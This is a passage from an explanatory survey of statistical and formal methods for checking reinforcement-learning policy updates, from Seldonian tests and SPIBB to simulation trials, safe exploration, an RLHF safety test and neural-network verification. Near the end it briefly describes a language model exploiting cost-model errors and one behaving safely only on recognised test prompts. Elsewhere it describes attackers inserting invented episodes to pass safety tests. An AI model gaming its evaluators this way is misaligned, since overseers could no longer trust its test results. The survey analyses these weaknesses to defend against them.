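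*Student's t-test* assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). This is a good approximation with enough episodes, but the number needed can be very large when a few episodes carry most of the weight. The *bootstrap* draws 2,000 samples from the log, with replacement, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of their averages. The version in the 2015 algorithm, called BCa, also corrects for skewed data. It assumes that the log represents the rare, heavily weighted episodes well enough for resampling to work.

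Thomas and colleagues compared the three methods on artificial data from a skewed distribution, using samples of 20 to 2,000 values and 100,000 trials. They allowed each method an error rate of up to 5%.

| Method | Extra assumption | How often the bound was too high |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | Never |
| t-test | The average is normally distributed | Less than 5% in small samples, approaching 5% in large ones |
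| BCa bootstrap | Resampling reproduces the true uncertainty | About 5% at every sample size |

They call the concentration inequality "safe" and the other two "semi-safe", because the other two rest on assumptions that are reasonable but false. The artificial data also varied relatively little, with a standard deviation 0.7 times their mean, whereas for the robot's weights after ten crossings it is 4.5 times the mean. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, point out that the normality assumption fails when there are few episodes, and they consider the bootstrap too optimistic. When a false acceptance would do serious harm and episodes are long, only the concentration inequality offers a guarantee, but it may reject almost every candidate.

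### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 algorithm sets a minimum for the same reward that the system is trying to maximise. The robot's operator would rather let it maximise deliveries and limit its failures separately. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the approach to constraints of this kind. They call algorithms that satisfy such constraints *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

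$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where D is the data, a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns, and g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. There can be several constraints, each with its own δ. The user supplies g and δ, and the designer of the algorithm has to make sure that the inequality holds. As before, the algorithm picks a candidate with one part of the data and tests it on another, and it may return "No Solution Found".

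In the reinforcement learning version, users only have to recognise undesirable behaviour in a finished episode, for instance by scoring the episode −1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. They do not need to know how often a given policy would cause it. The new policy must not make the behaviour more common than it was under the initial policy. For the robot, the limit is therefore the initial policy's rate rather than an absolute 5%. Thomas and colleagues state that the framework does not cover harmful behaviour that the user never thought of.

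The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe policy across all the logs it might receive, including those for which it returns nothing. With δ = 0.05, an algorithm that returned a policy for only 6% of logs could satisfy the guarantee even if five out of six of those policies were unsafe.

The 2019 paper tests the method on simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes. The policy is a *bolus calculator*, which sets the amount of insulin a person injects before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. Each episode simulated one day using a detailed model of human metabolism. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent, with especially large penalties for dangerous levels. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues compared their algorithm with a standard one that estimated each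 policy's performance by importance weighting and returned the policy with the best estimate, without a safety test.

Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward also penalised low blood sugar. The penalty did not help when its estimate was wrong.

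No errors in 200 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Five months of data is only about 150 episodes, which is surprisingly few. Short episodes probably explain much of this, because a day includes only a few meals and so few importance weights are multiplied together. The same result is unlikely for a delivery robot that makes hundreds of decisions per run. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of principle and do not recommend using the learned policies on patients.

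### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

An acceptance test accepts or rejects an update as a whole. If a candidate policy improves how the robot handles crossings but also sends it through the courtyard, where the log has almost no data, the test rejects both changes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) presents a method, SPIBB, that would keep the change at the crossings and leave the robot's route as it was.

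SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the log for each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. The rest of the probability goes to whichever well-documented action has the highest estimated value. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with four actions, which appear here under names that suit the robot:

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Old probability | New probability | Looser variant |
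|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wait | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Squeeze past | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Squeezing past has the highest estimated value, but the estimate is based on too few attempts, so its probability stays at 0.2. The looser variant can make an action with too little data less likely, but never more likely. It has no proof of safety, although it did better than the strict version in most of the experiments.

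The strict version comes with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is at most ζ below the old policy's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\text{estimated improvement}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. For a fixed V_max, ζ grows in proportion to the planning horizon 1/(1−γ), while the amount of data needed for importance weighting grows exponentially with episode length. Simão and colleagues and Laroche and colleagues both consider this a major advantage.

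The bound is still far too loose to use. Laroche and colleagues first test SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four actions and γ = 0.95, where total reward lies between 0 and 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of about 128, minus the estimated improvement. Reducing the 128 to 0.1 would take about 33 million visits to every action the policy is free to change. In practice the user picks N by experiment, so the evidence for SPIBB's safety comes from its test results.

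For each setting, Laroche and colleagues generated a new log 100,000 times, trained a policy on it with each method, and recorded the average result and the average over the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning from the log improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced a disastrous one, because it overestimated actions that appeared in the log only once or twice and happened to turn out well. The looser SPIBB variant stayed above the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs. On randomly generated problems with an old policy that was already very good, every method except SPIBB was unsafe in its worst runs. When the old policy was bad, ordinary learning did best on both average reward and safety, and SPIBB was too cautious with small logs.

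High-confidence policy improvement was one of the methods compared with SPIBB. On the grid it was "near safe", but its reward was well short of the best possible. Laroche and colleagues used an unusual form of the method, however. They left out the concentration inequality as too conservative and the bootstrap as too slow, and ran the t-test with δ = 0.9, which means 10% confidence. At that setting, the "lower bound" is about 1.28 standard errors *above* the estimated reward, so the test gives uncertain candidates a bonus. They also chose the best of 11 blends using the same test data. They report that δ = 0.9 gave the best compromise between average and worst-case results among the values they tried. Their comparison therefore shows that SPIBB beats a very permissive version of the test. A 95% test would probably have kept the old policy much more often and accepted fewer updates, both good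 and bad.

For problems with too many states to count, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the log contains. In a simulated helicopter task with logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, a standard neural-network learner did worse than the old policy on average. SPIBB improved the average, and with N of at least 8 it also improved the worst 10% of the 300 runs.

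Later versions relax the copying rule. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the hard threshold with a budget that lets the policy change an action's probability a lot where the data are good but only a little where they are poor. Simão and colleagues deal with logs of human decisions, such as medical records, where nobody knows the old policy's probabilities. They estimate these from how often each action appears, which adds an error that shrinks as the log grows. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) changes the policy only at points where the data support an improvement with high confidence and follows the old policy elsewhere, which yields a short list of changes that a clinician could review.

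The original SPIBB protects only the expected reward, so a new policy could deliver more parcels but also fail more often. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) combines SPIBB with Seldonian safety constraints for problems with a finite number of states.

### An acceptance test for automated driving

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, built the 2015 test into a continuing loop for a simulated car. The car drives 39 episodes with its current policy, 13 for training and 26 for testing. The learning algorithm produces a candidate, and the loop accepts it if the bootstrap's lower bound on its reward, normally at 90% confidence, is higher than the current policy's estimated reward. If the loop rejects the candidate, the car collects more episodes with its current policy.

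Hu and colleagues compared their planner with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that adopts updates without testing them first. They used three scenarios: a truck that suddenly cuts in 15 metres ahead, a car 10 metres ahead that brakes hard, and ordinary driving on a congested three-lane motorway. Their planner's total reward was 44.7% higher than PPO's in the cut-in scenario, 108.2% in the braking scenario and 64.4% on the motorway. Once trained, it avoided all collisions in both emergencies, although PPO also avoided them all in the braking scenario. Hu and colleagues also compared confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%, and found that higher levels led to fewer updates and steadier progress.

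Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as "monotonic", meaning that each accepted policy is better than the last. Their learning curves are much smoother than PPO's, but the test is weaker than its 90% confidence level implies. It doesn't account for sampling error in the current policy's score, which may be based on as few as 26 episodes. After a rejection, it also reuses the same test episodes and adds new ones, so successive candidates have several chances to pass on overlapping data.

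Reward scaling creates another problem. Thomas and colleagues rescale total reward to between 0 and 1, so an episode with a weight near zero counts like the worst possible outcome. Hu and colleagues rescale it to between −1 and 1, so the same episode counts as average. If the current policy is poor and scores −0.3, and the candidate behaves so differently that nearly all its weights are close to zero, the candidate's estimated reward is close to 0, with very little apparent uncertainty. It could then pass although the log contains almost no evidence about it.

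### Outdated and corrupted logs

Importance weights correct for a change of policy, but not for a change in the environment. Suppose the robot's log comes from the summer and the candidate will drive in winter. The environment's part of each episode's probability no longer cancels in the weight, because a skid after braking is much more likely on ice. More summer data would narrow the confidence bound around the candidate's summer performance rather than its winter performance. Theocharous and colleagues regard such changes as a routine problem in marketing, where trends and seasons constantly alter how customers respond.

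*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Yash Chandak and colleagues, 2020) treats the candidate's estimated past performance as a time series, extends the trend into the future, and applies the safety test to the forecast. Suppose the candidate's weighted failure rate was 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.0% and 3.5% in four successive months. The average is 2.75%, but a straight-line forecast for the next month is 4.0%, and the uncertainty of the forecast could easily push the bound over 5%. The method assumes that the environment changes smoothly, so it could pick up a gradual rise in pedestrian traffic but would miss a sudden change such as the first night of frost.

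A log can also contain false data. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Pinar Ozisik and Philip Thomas found that some existing tests are extremely sensitive to even a few invented episodes added by an attacker. Importance weighting causes this sensitivity. In the robot example with ten crossings, one invented success with a weight of 110 raises the estimated success rate in a log of 1,000 episodes by about 11 percentage points. Five of them would raise the t-test's 95% lower bound by about 30 points, enough to get many unsafe candidates accepted.

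Ozisik and Thomas solve this by capping the weights. With a cap of 5, an invented episode can add at most half a percentage point to the estimate. The cap also lowers the estimates for good candidates that differ a lot from the current policy, so the loop rejects more of them.

Capping does not correct ordinary recording errors. If the robot's bump sensor misses one collision in five, a candidate that fails 5.5% of the time will appear to fail 4.4% of the time. With a large enough log, the test will accept it, and neither the weights nor the confidence bound will reveal the error.

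## Trials of the new policy in simulation and on held-out tasks

Data logged under the old policy provides little evidence about a candidate that behaves very differently. Running the candidate avoids this problem. Each trial is a direct observation of the new policy, so the check needs no importance weights and the statistics are much simpler.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a candidate fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes. It then gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out a failure rate of p or higher, at 95% confidence, once that probability is at most 5%:

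$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Claim about the failure rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | Just over a day |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 days |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 164 years |

These are the smallest tests that can support each claim, and a policy must have no failures to pass them. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed for the 5% limit from 59 to 93. A robot policy with a true failure rate of 3% is below the limit but would pass the 59-trial check only 17% of the time. It would pass the 1,000-trial check from the start of the report, which allows up to 38 failures, about 94% of the time.

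Trials can easily miss rare, severe harms. Suppose a candidate policy seriously injures someone once in 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no injury, yet a fleet using that policy for a million deliveries a year would injure about 100 people. The operator would also have to repeat the test for every new candidate, because one policy's results don't show that another is safe. Counting near misses or deliberately staging dangerous situations yields more information per run, but the conclusion then depends on knowing or assuming how often near misses turn into injuries, or how often those situations arise in normal use. Trials alone can support a limit on common failures, but a limit on rare injuries needs some other support, such as a top speed too low to hurt anyone.

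### Testing a policy that nobody has tested

Running the trials on the campus exposes people there to the risk that the check is supposed to rule out. The courtyard policy failed 44 times in 1,000 trials, about 14 more than the current policy would have in as many runs. Those extra failures may be acceptable if they are bumps, but not if they are injuries. Stopping early helps against very bad candidates, since one that fails in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of failing within the first ten, but it doesn't help if the first failure is serious.

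One way round the problem is to run the trials in a simulator, where failures are harmless. The simulator's errors then pass into the verdict. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much damage they can do. Let f* be the function that gives the true next state from the current state and action, before random noise with standard deviation σ, and let f be the simulator's version of it. For episodes of T steps with a cost of at most C_max per step,

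$$\big|J_C(\pi,f)-J_C(\pi,f^*)\big|\;\le\;\frac{T\,C_{\max}}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|f(s_t,a_t)-f^*(s_t,a_t)\big\|\Big]$$

T·C_max is the largest total cost an episode can have. For the robot this is 1, because the episode ends at the first failure. Noise is in the denominator because random jolts make the true next state harder to distinguish from the simulated one.

Suppose the jolts are about 1 centimetre per step and the simulator is off by a tenth of a millimetre. Each step can then add up to 0.01 to the gap between the simulated and the true failure rate. After 100 steps the bound reaches 1, which is useless because two failure rates can never differ by more than that. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point over those 100 steps, the simulator would have to be accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. The real gap is usually much smaller than the bound,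 because the errors don't all push the robot towards a collision, but we can't tell from the bound how much smaller.

Running more simulated trials doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians always step aside and real ones sometimes don't, a million runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of the real failure rate. Simulation makes 3 million runs practical, but they support a claimed failure rate of one in a million only if the simulator's error is below one in a million. Confirming that could take as many real runs as the simulator was meant to replace.

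A designer who doesn't trust any single simulator can train a policy on many. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) train on a family of simulated tasks, which can differ in friction or obstacle position, and look for one policy that meets the constraint in all of them. The real system starts with that policy and gradually mixes in more ambitious ones, picking one policy at random at the start of each episode. If the safe policy fails in 2% of runs, an unknown policy can be used in 3% of runs without raising the overall failure rate above 5%, even if it fails every time.

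Their guarantee holds with high probability if the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones and if, in every task, some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. They tested the method only in a small grid world. The mixing also limits only the average risk across runs. On the 3% of runs that use the new policy, a pedestrian who meets the robot is exposed to that policy's full risk.

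### Policies that are safe under every plausible model

The other way round the problem is to learn a model of the environment from real data and keep track of where the model is unsure. In *ActSafe* (2024), Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a best guess μ for the next state together with an uncertainty σ for that guess. The uncertainty is small where the system has data and large elsewhere. After n episodes, the functions close enough to the best guess everywhere form the set

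$$\mathcal{Q}_n=\big\{f:\;|\mu_n(s,a)-f(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{for all } s,a\big\}$$

If there are several state variables, the condition applies to each. The theory gives a width β large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment lies in all of these sets. A function is a plausible model if it has been in every set so far. The pessimistic cost of a policy, P_n(π), is its highest expected cost under any plausible model.

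ActSafe starts from a few policies already known to be safe. It admits a new policy π if it can find an admitted policy π′ for which

$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

where D limits how much the cost can differ between the two policies. For a fixed number of episodes, the system runs whichever admitted policy leads it to the states where the model is least certain. The new data shrink the set of plausible models, the pessimistic costs fall, and more policies qualify. After that the system turns to collecting reward, still within the limit.

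Suppose three models of pedestrian behaviour remain plausible, and the robot's courtyard route fails in 2%, 4% and 9% of runs under them. The check rejects the route because the worst-case failure rate, 9%, is too high. The robot keeps to accepted routes but prioritises those along the edge of the courtyard, where the models disagree. If the data it collects there rule out the third model, the worst case drops to 4% and the courtyard route passes the check, even though the robot has never driven it.

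If the true environment is among the plausible models, the pessimistic cost is at least as high as the true cost for every policy at once. The learning algorithm can therefore try thousands of candidates against the same data without weakening the guarantee. In the 2015 safety test, which is a statistical test on held-out data, each extra candidate adds another chance of error.

The method's guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The environment and the cost must vary smoothly, the noise must be Gaussian, and the true dynamics must belong to a known class of functions with a known limit on their complexity. The system must also start with at least one safe policy. Under these conditions, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the system runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. They also prove that after enough episodes the result is nearly as good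 as the best policy the system can reach by safe steps, though a better policy may exist that it cannot reach this way. The number of episodes required can be very large, because the formula for it contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

In the experiments with Gaussian processes, ActSafe had ten episodes to explore a pendulum and a cart with a pole, both simulated. It incurred no safety cost in either. A version that used the model's best guess and ignored its uncertainty did, which is good evidence that ActSafe's pessimism about uncertain outcomes prevented that cost. ActSafe also ended with a lower reward than the less cautious methods.

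For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used the differences between their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. This version violated constraints much less than earlier methods, including constrained policy optimization, but violations during its 200,000-step warm-up did not count. A freshly initialised network cannot usefully predict what is dangerous, so a real robot would need initial data from supervised driving or a closed course. The robot must therefore still act before its policy can be checked, though only during this initial period.

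Finding the exact worst case over infinitely many models is also too hard. Vignola and colleagues object that practical methods use rules of thumb instead and so lose the guarantee. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number M of random models, trims them to fit the data as it arrives, and requires the candidate to meet a slightly stricter limit, d − Δ, in every one. If at least one sampled model is close to the truth, the simulator bound above implies that the candidate's true cost is at most Δ higher than its cost under that model, and therefore at most d. This holds in all episodes with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where one δ covers the chance that no sampled model is close to the truth and the other the chance that misleading data make the trimming wrong.

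The number of models follows from the same reasoning as the number of trials. If a random model has probability q of being close enough, the probability that none of M models is close enough is (1−q)^M. In the proof, the lower limit on q shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables, so the required M can become enormous. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian-process experiments and 5 in their neural-network version. For a 95% chance that at least one model is close enough, q would have to be about 9.5% with 30 models and 45% with 5. They acknowledge that the formula requires far more models than they found necessary, and that the theorem does not apply to the neural version. Their main Gaussian-process runs also used a faster sampling method that the theory does not cover.

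On the pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL met the constraint in every episode across five random seeds, while a version that used only the average model broke it on both. In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps a second. SBSRL then learned on the track for 75 episodes, with three seeds. It collected more reward than the starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

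The safety constraint limited the energy lost in collisions but allowed light contact with the tyres, so a policy counted as "safe" could still have collisions. The sample is also small. Even 225 independent episodes with no violations would be consistent with a true violation rate of 1.3%.

Like the tests on logged data, both methods rely on the environment staying the same. ActSafe's set of plausible models includes only those that fit everything the system has recorded, so after a summer's data, the first icy day would put the true environment outside the set. The check would then approve policies with full confidence using models that are all wrong.

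### A safety test for language models

Testing a candidate language model carries little risk of causing the harm the test is meant to detect, because nobody has to read or act on its answers. The difficulty is deciding which answers count as failures. A robot's collisions are easy to record, but thousands of answers have to be judged, usually by another model.

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that this second model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (2023) splits the preferences between a reward model, which scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. Training maximises the reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below zero. The method does not check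 whether the finished model meets that limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one, following the Seldonian design. They train the candidate under a deliberately stricter cost limit, so that it is likely to pass the test. The candidate then answers m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores each answer. From the average score C̄ and the standard deviation s, a t-test gives the upper bound

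$$U=\bar{C}+\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

where t is a value from Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. If U is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise the developer can go back to the earlier model. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost is above zero is at most δ, provided that the average score is normally distributed and the prompts in use resemble those in the test.

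With 4,000 test prompts, the number used in the experiments, the safety margin is only 2% of a standard deviation. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern, and most of the risk is that the average cost can hide harmful answers. If nine answers in ten score −2 and the tenth scores +15, the average is −0.3, so the model could pass even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful.

Nothing in Chittepu and colleagues' training also makes a cost of zero the border between harmless and harmful answers. They train their cost model only on which of two answers to the same prompt is more harmful, and adding 10 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well. They left out the extra terms that *Safe RLHF* used to push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down.

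The trials used three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Thirty runs on the smallest, each with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1, measured how often the method returns an unsafe model. All 30 candidates passed the test and were safe according to the cost model on a larger set of prompts. No errors in 30 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%, just below the 10% that δ allows. Because the test rejected no candidates, the experiment is evidence that the cautious training works, but not that the test would catch an unsafe candidate.

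A second experiment compared five cost limits from 0 down to −12, with one run for each. The new method met all five, while *Safe RLHF* missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. A separate language model, GPT-4o mini, compared answers to 100 unseen prompts from the two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It rated the new method's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. Of these results, only this last one doesn't depend on the cost model used in training, but it is also the least clear-cut.

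### Falling back when no improvement is established

*Best-of-N sampling* changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. The model writes N answers to each prompt, and a scoring model picks the one to send. N = 1 gives the original behaviour, and each larger N gives a candidate policy. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing among them. For each N, the method calculates a lower confidence bound on the improvement over N = 1, with the bounds widened so that they hold for all values of N together. The rule picks the N with the highest bound, or stays with N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

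The rule needs a log with one answer per prompt and a true measure of that answer's quality, plus fresh answers that need no grading. Comparing each logged answer with the fresh ones gives its rank, which determines its importance weight. If the answer beats a share u of the model's other answers and ties are negligible, the weight is N·u^(N−1). For N = 8, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, and one that beats 50% has a weight of 0.06. At N = 256, the weights are so uneven that a log of 3,973 prompts carries about as much information as 25 equally weighted prompts.

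Schweisthal and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can mark. With a weak scoring model, the selected answers' scores kept rising as the number of samples, N, increased, but their accuracy could peak and then fall. For Qwen3.5-4B, the original behaviour was the best choice, so any larger N did harm. Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy was harmful in 73 of 100 repetitions. The fallback rule reduced this to 14 and cut the average loss from 0.82 to 0.19 percentage points.

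The 14% rate of harmful choices is still well above the rule's 5% target. The guarantee holds only as the log grows without limit, and at N = 256 the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 85% of the time. A simpler estimator, which used only the weights and no model to predict quality, reduced harmful choices to 1% but was much more conservative. With a good scoring model, best-of-256 would have added 3.1 points to the same model's accuracy. The simpler estimator gained 0.4 points and the main one 2.2.

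### What more trials cannot reveal

The safety test by Chittepu and colleagues is vulnerable to the problem seen in the GSM8K result. There, best-of-N selection raised the score while true quality fell, because it favoured answers that the scoring model overrated. Training against a cost model can similarly teach the language model to write text that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless. The test uses new prompts but the same cost model, so any cost-model error that the candidate learned to exploit in training will also make it look safer in the test. Testing on 4 million prompts instead of 4,000 would reduce sampling error but would not correct this bias.

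Human labels on a random sample of the candidate's answers would partly make up for the cost model's faults. If careful readers find nothing harmful in 59 answers, we can be 95% confident that they would call fewer than 5% of the candidate's answers harmful, however inaccurate the cost model is. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 labels per candidate, with none harmful, which is expensive but possible.

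Even accurate labels don't make a test reliable if its prompts differ from those the model receives in use. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use, and they expect users to rephrase harmful requests to get past the model. Suppose 1% of the test prompts ask for dangerous help and the candidate gives it half the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. If such requests grow to 20% of the traffic after release, the same model's failure rate rises to 10%.

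Finally, the candidate has to behave in the test as it would in use. A language model that could tell test prompts from real ones might answer only the test prompts safely, and adding more test prompts would not reveal this.

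## Formal proofs about a policy or a region of policies

A formal proof can show that a policy meets the constraint in every situation in a stated set, whereas trials test only a sample of situations and can miss failures. The proof can cover a single candidate policy or every policy in a region of parameters around one that already meets the constraint.

### Soundness and incompleteness

Scrivens calls a gate *sound* if every candidate it accepts is safe. The designer of a sound gate therefore doesn't need to choose an error probability δ or add up the probability of false acceptances over many updates.

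Soundness holds only within the proof's mathematical model. Suppose an engineer proves that the delivery robot brakes whenever its laser scanner reports an obstacle within one metre. The proof is valid for every possible reading, but a laser beam can pass through a glass door, so the scanner may miss the door and the robot may drive into it.

Sound oracles are usually *incomplete*, meaning they reject some safe policies because they can't find a proof for them, so a failed proof is not evidence that a policy is unsafe. Within the model, a sound oracle's only errors are false rejections, and its usefulness depends on how many it makes.

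### Verifying each candidate after it is proposed

In a small finite world, an oracle can examine every case. For example, a recent frozen-lake check by Anisimov and colleagues goes through a list of the squares next to a hole and looks at the policy's preferred move on each. This is an elementary form of *model checking*, which establishes a property of a finite system by examining its states. If the list includes every such square, the check is sound and complete.

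Anisimov and colleagues used this count to score the policies they trained. After they used ordinary learning to retrain a policy on a lake with holes in different places, the policy's preferred move was permitted on only 88% of the listed squares of the original lake. This happened in all ten runs, so an oracle applying the check would have rejected all ten policies.

Most robots have continuous inputs, such as distances and speeds, so nobody can list every combination. *Neural network verification* instead calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs. Its simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, replaces each number in the calculation with an interval from its lowest to its highest possible value.

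Suppose a tiny network with two weights, 1 and −0.5, controls a robot. It multiplies each of two sensor readings by its weight and adds the results, and the robot brakes, which is the safe action, when the sum is positive. If the first reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.8 and 1.2, the sum is smallest when the first is 0.9 and the second is 1.2, which gives 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Because this minimum is positive, this one calculation proves that the robot brakes for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings in these ranges.

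Now suppose the two readings are always equal and can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 1.2. The true sum is half the reading, so it never falls below 0.1 and the policy is safe. Interval bound propagation treats the readings as independent and calculates a minimum of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the proof fails. In a deep network, such overestimates of the range build up from layer to layer. Tighter methods, such as CROWN, need more computation. Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, judge that neural network verification can work for small networks but doesn't yet scale to deep ones.

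Even where verification is fast enough, the oracle must produce a new proof for every candidate, and a rejection alone doesn't indicate what the learning algorithm should propose instead. Proving in advance that a region of parameters is safe avoids both problems.

### SafeAdapt and its certified box

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, certifies a region once and then keeps every update inside it:

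1. List the states that have forbidden actions, together with the actions that are permitted there.
2. Around the current policy's parameters, find the largest box in which every policy provably prefers a permitted action in every listed state.
3. Let any learning algorithm propose an update. If a parameter has left its interval, clip it back to the nearest end.

The box in step 2 also comes from interval bound propagation, but with the inputs fixed and the weights varying. In the two-weight network, suppose both inputs are 1, so the sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If each weight can change by up to a, the sum is lowest when both weights fall by a, which makes it 0.5 − 2a. It stays positive as long as a is less than 0.25.

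Suppose the box lets each weight move by up to 0.24. The first weight must then stay between 0.76 and 1.24, and the second between −0.74 and −0.26. If the learning algorithm proposes weights of 0.7 and −0.9, their sum is −0.2 and the robot would fail to brake. Clipping changes them to 0.76 and −0.74, which sum to 0.02, so the robot still brakes. But clipping also changes some safe proposals. Weights of 1.4 and −1.1 are safe because they sum to 0.3, but they lie outside the box, so SafeAdapt replaces them with 1.24 and −0.74.

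A real policy chooses among several actions, and its preferred action is either permitted or not. This yes-or-no condition provides no gradient for a search for the largest box. Anisimov and colleagues therefore use the total probability of the permitted actions, which must exceed M/(M + 1) in a state with M permitted actions. With two permitted actions, the threshold is 2/3. If their total probability exceeds it, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while the forbidden actions together have less than 1/3, so the preferred action must be permitted.

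The threshold is another source of incompleteness. In a state with five actions, a policy might give the only permitted action a probability of 0.25 and each of the others 0.1875. The policy is safe because the permitted action is the most probable, but its probability is far below the required 1/2.

Raising the total probability of the permitted actions without requiring it to reach a threshold would also not be enough. Suppose a policy gives two permitted actions probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and a forbidden one 0.40. Changing these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the permitted total from 0.60 to 0.61 but makes the forbidden action the most probable.

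### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the system learned to cross one lake and then retrained on another with holes in different places. In Poisoned Apple, it had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, then do the same with the apples in new positions.

The experiments compare SafeAdapt with unrestricted retraining and with *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), a standard method for reducing forgetting. EWC estimates how important each parameter was for the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. A large enough reward on the new task can outweigh this penalty, but SafeAdapt keeps its parameters inside their box whatever the reward. The table gives averages over ten runs.

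| Result after retraining | Unrestricted | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, old task: listed states with a safe choice | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, old task: safe episodes | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, old task: reward | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Frozen Lake, new task: reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, old task: listed states with a safe choice | 93% | 93% | 100% |
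| Poisoned Apple, old task: safe episodes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, old task: reward | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Poisoned Apple, new task: reward | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

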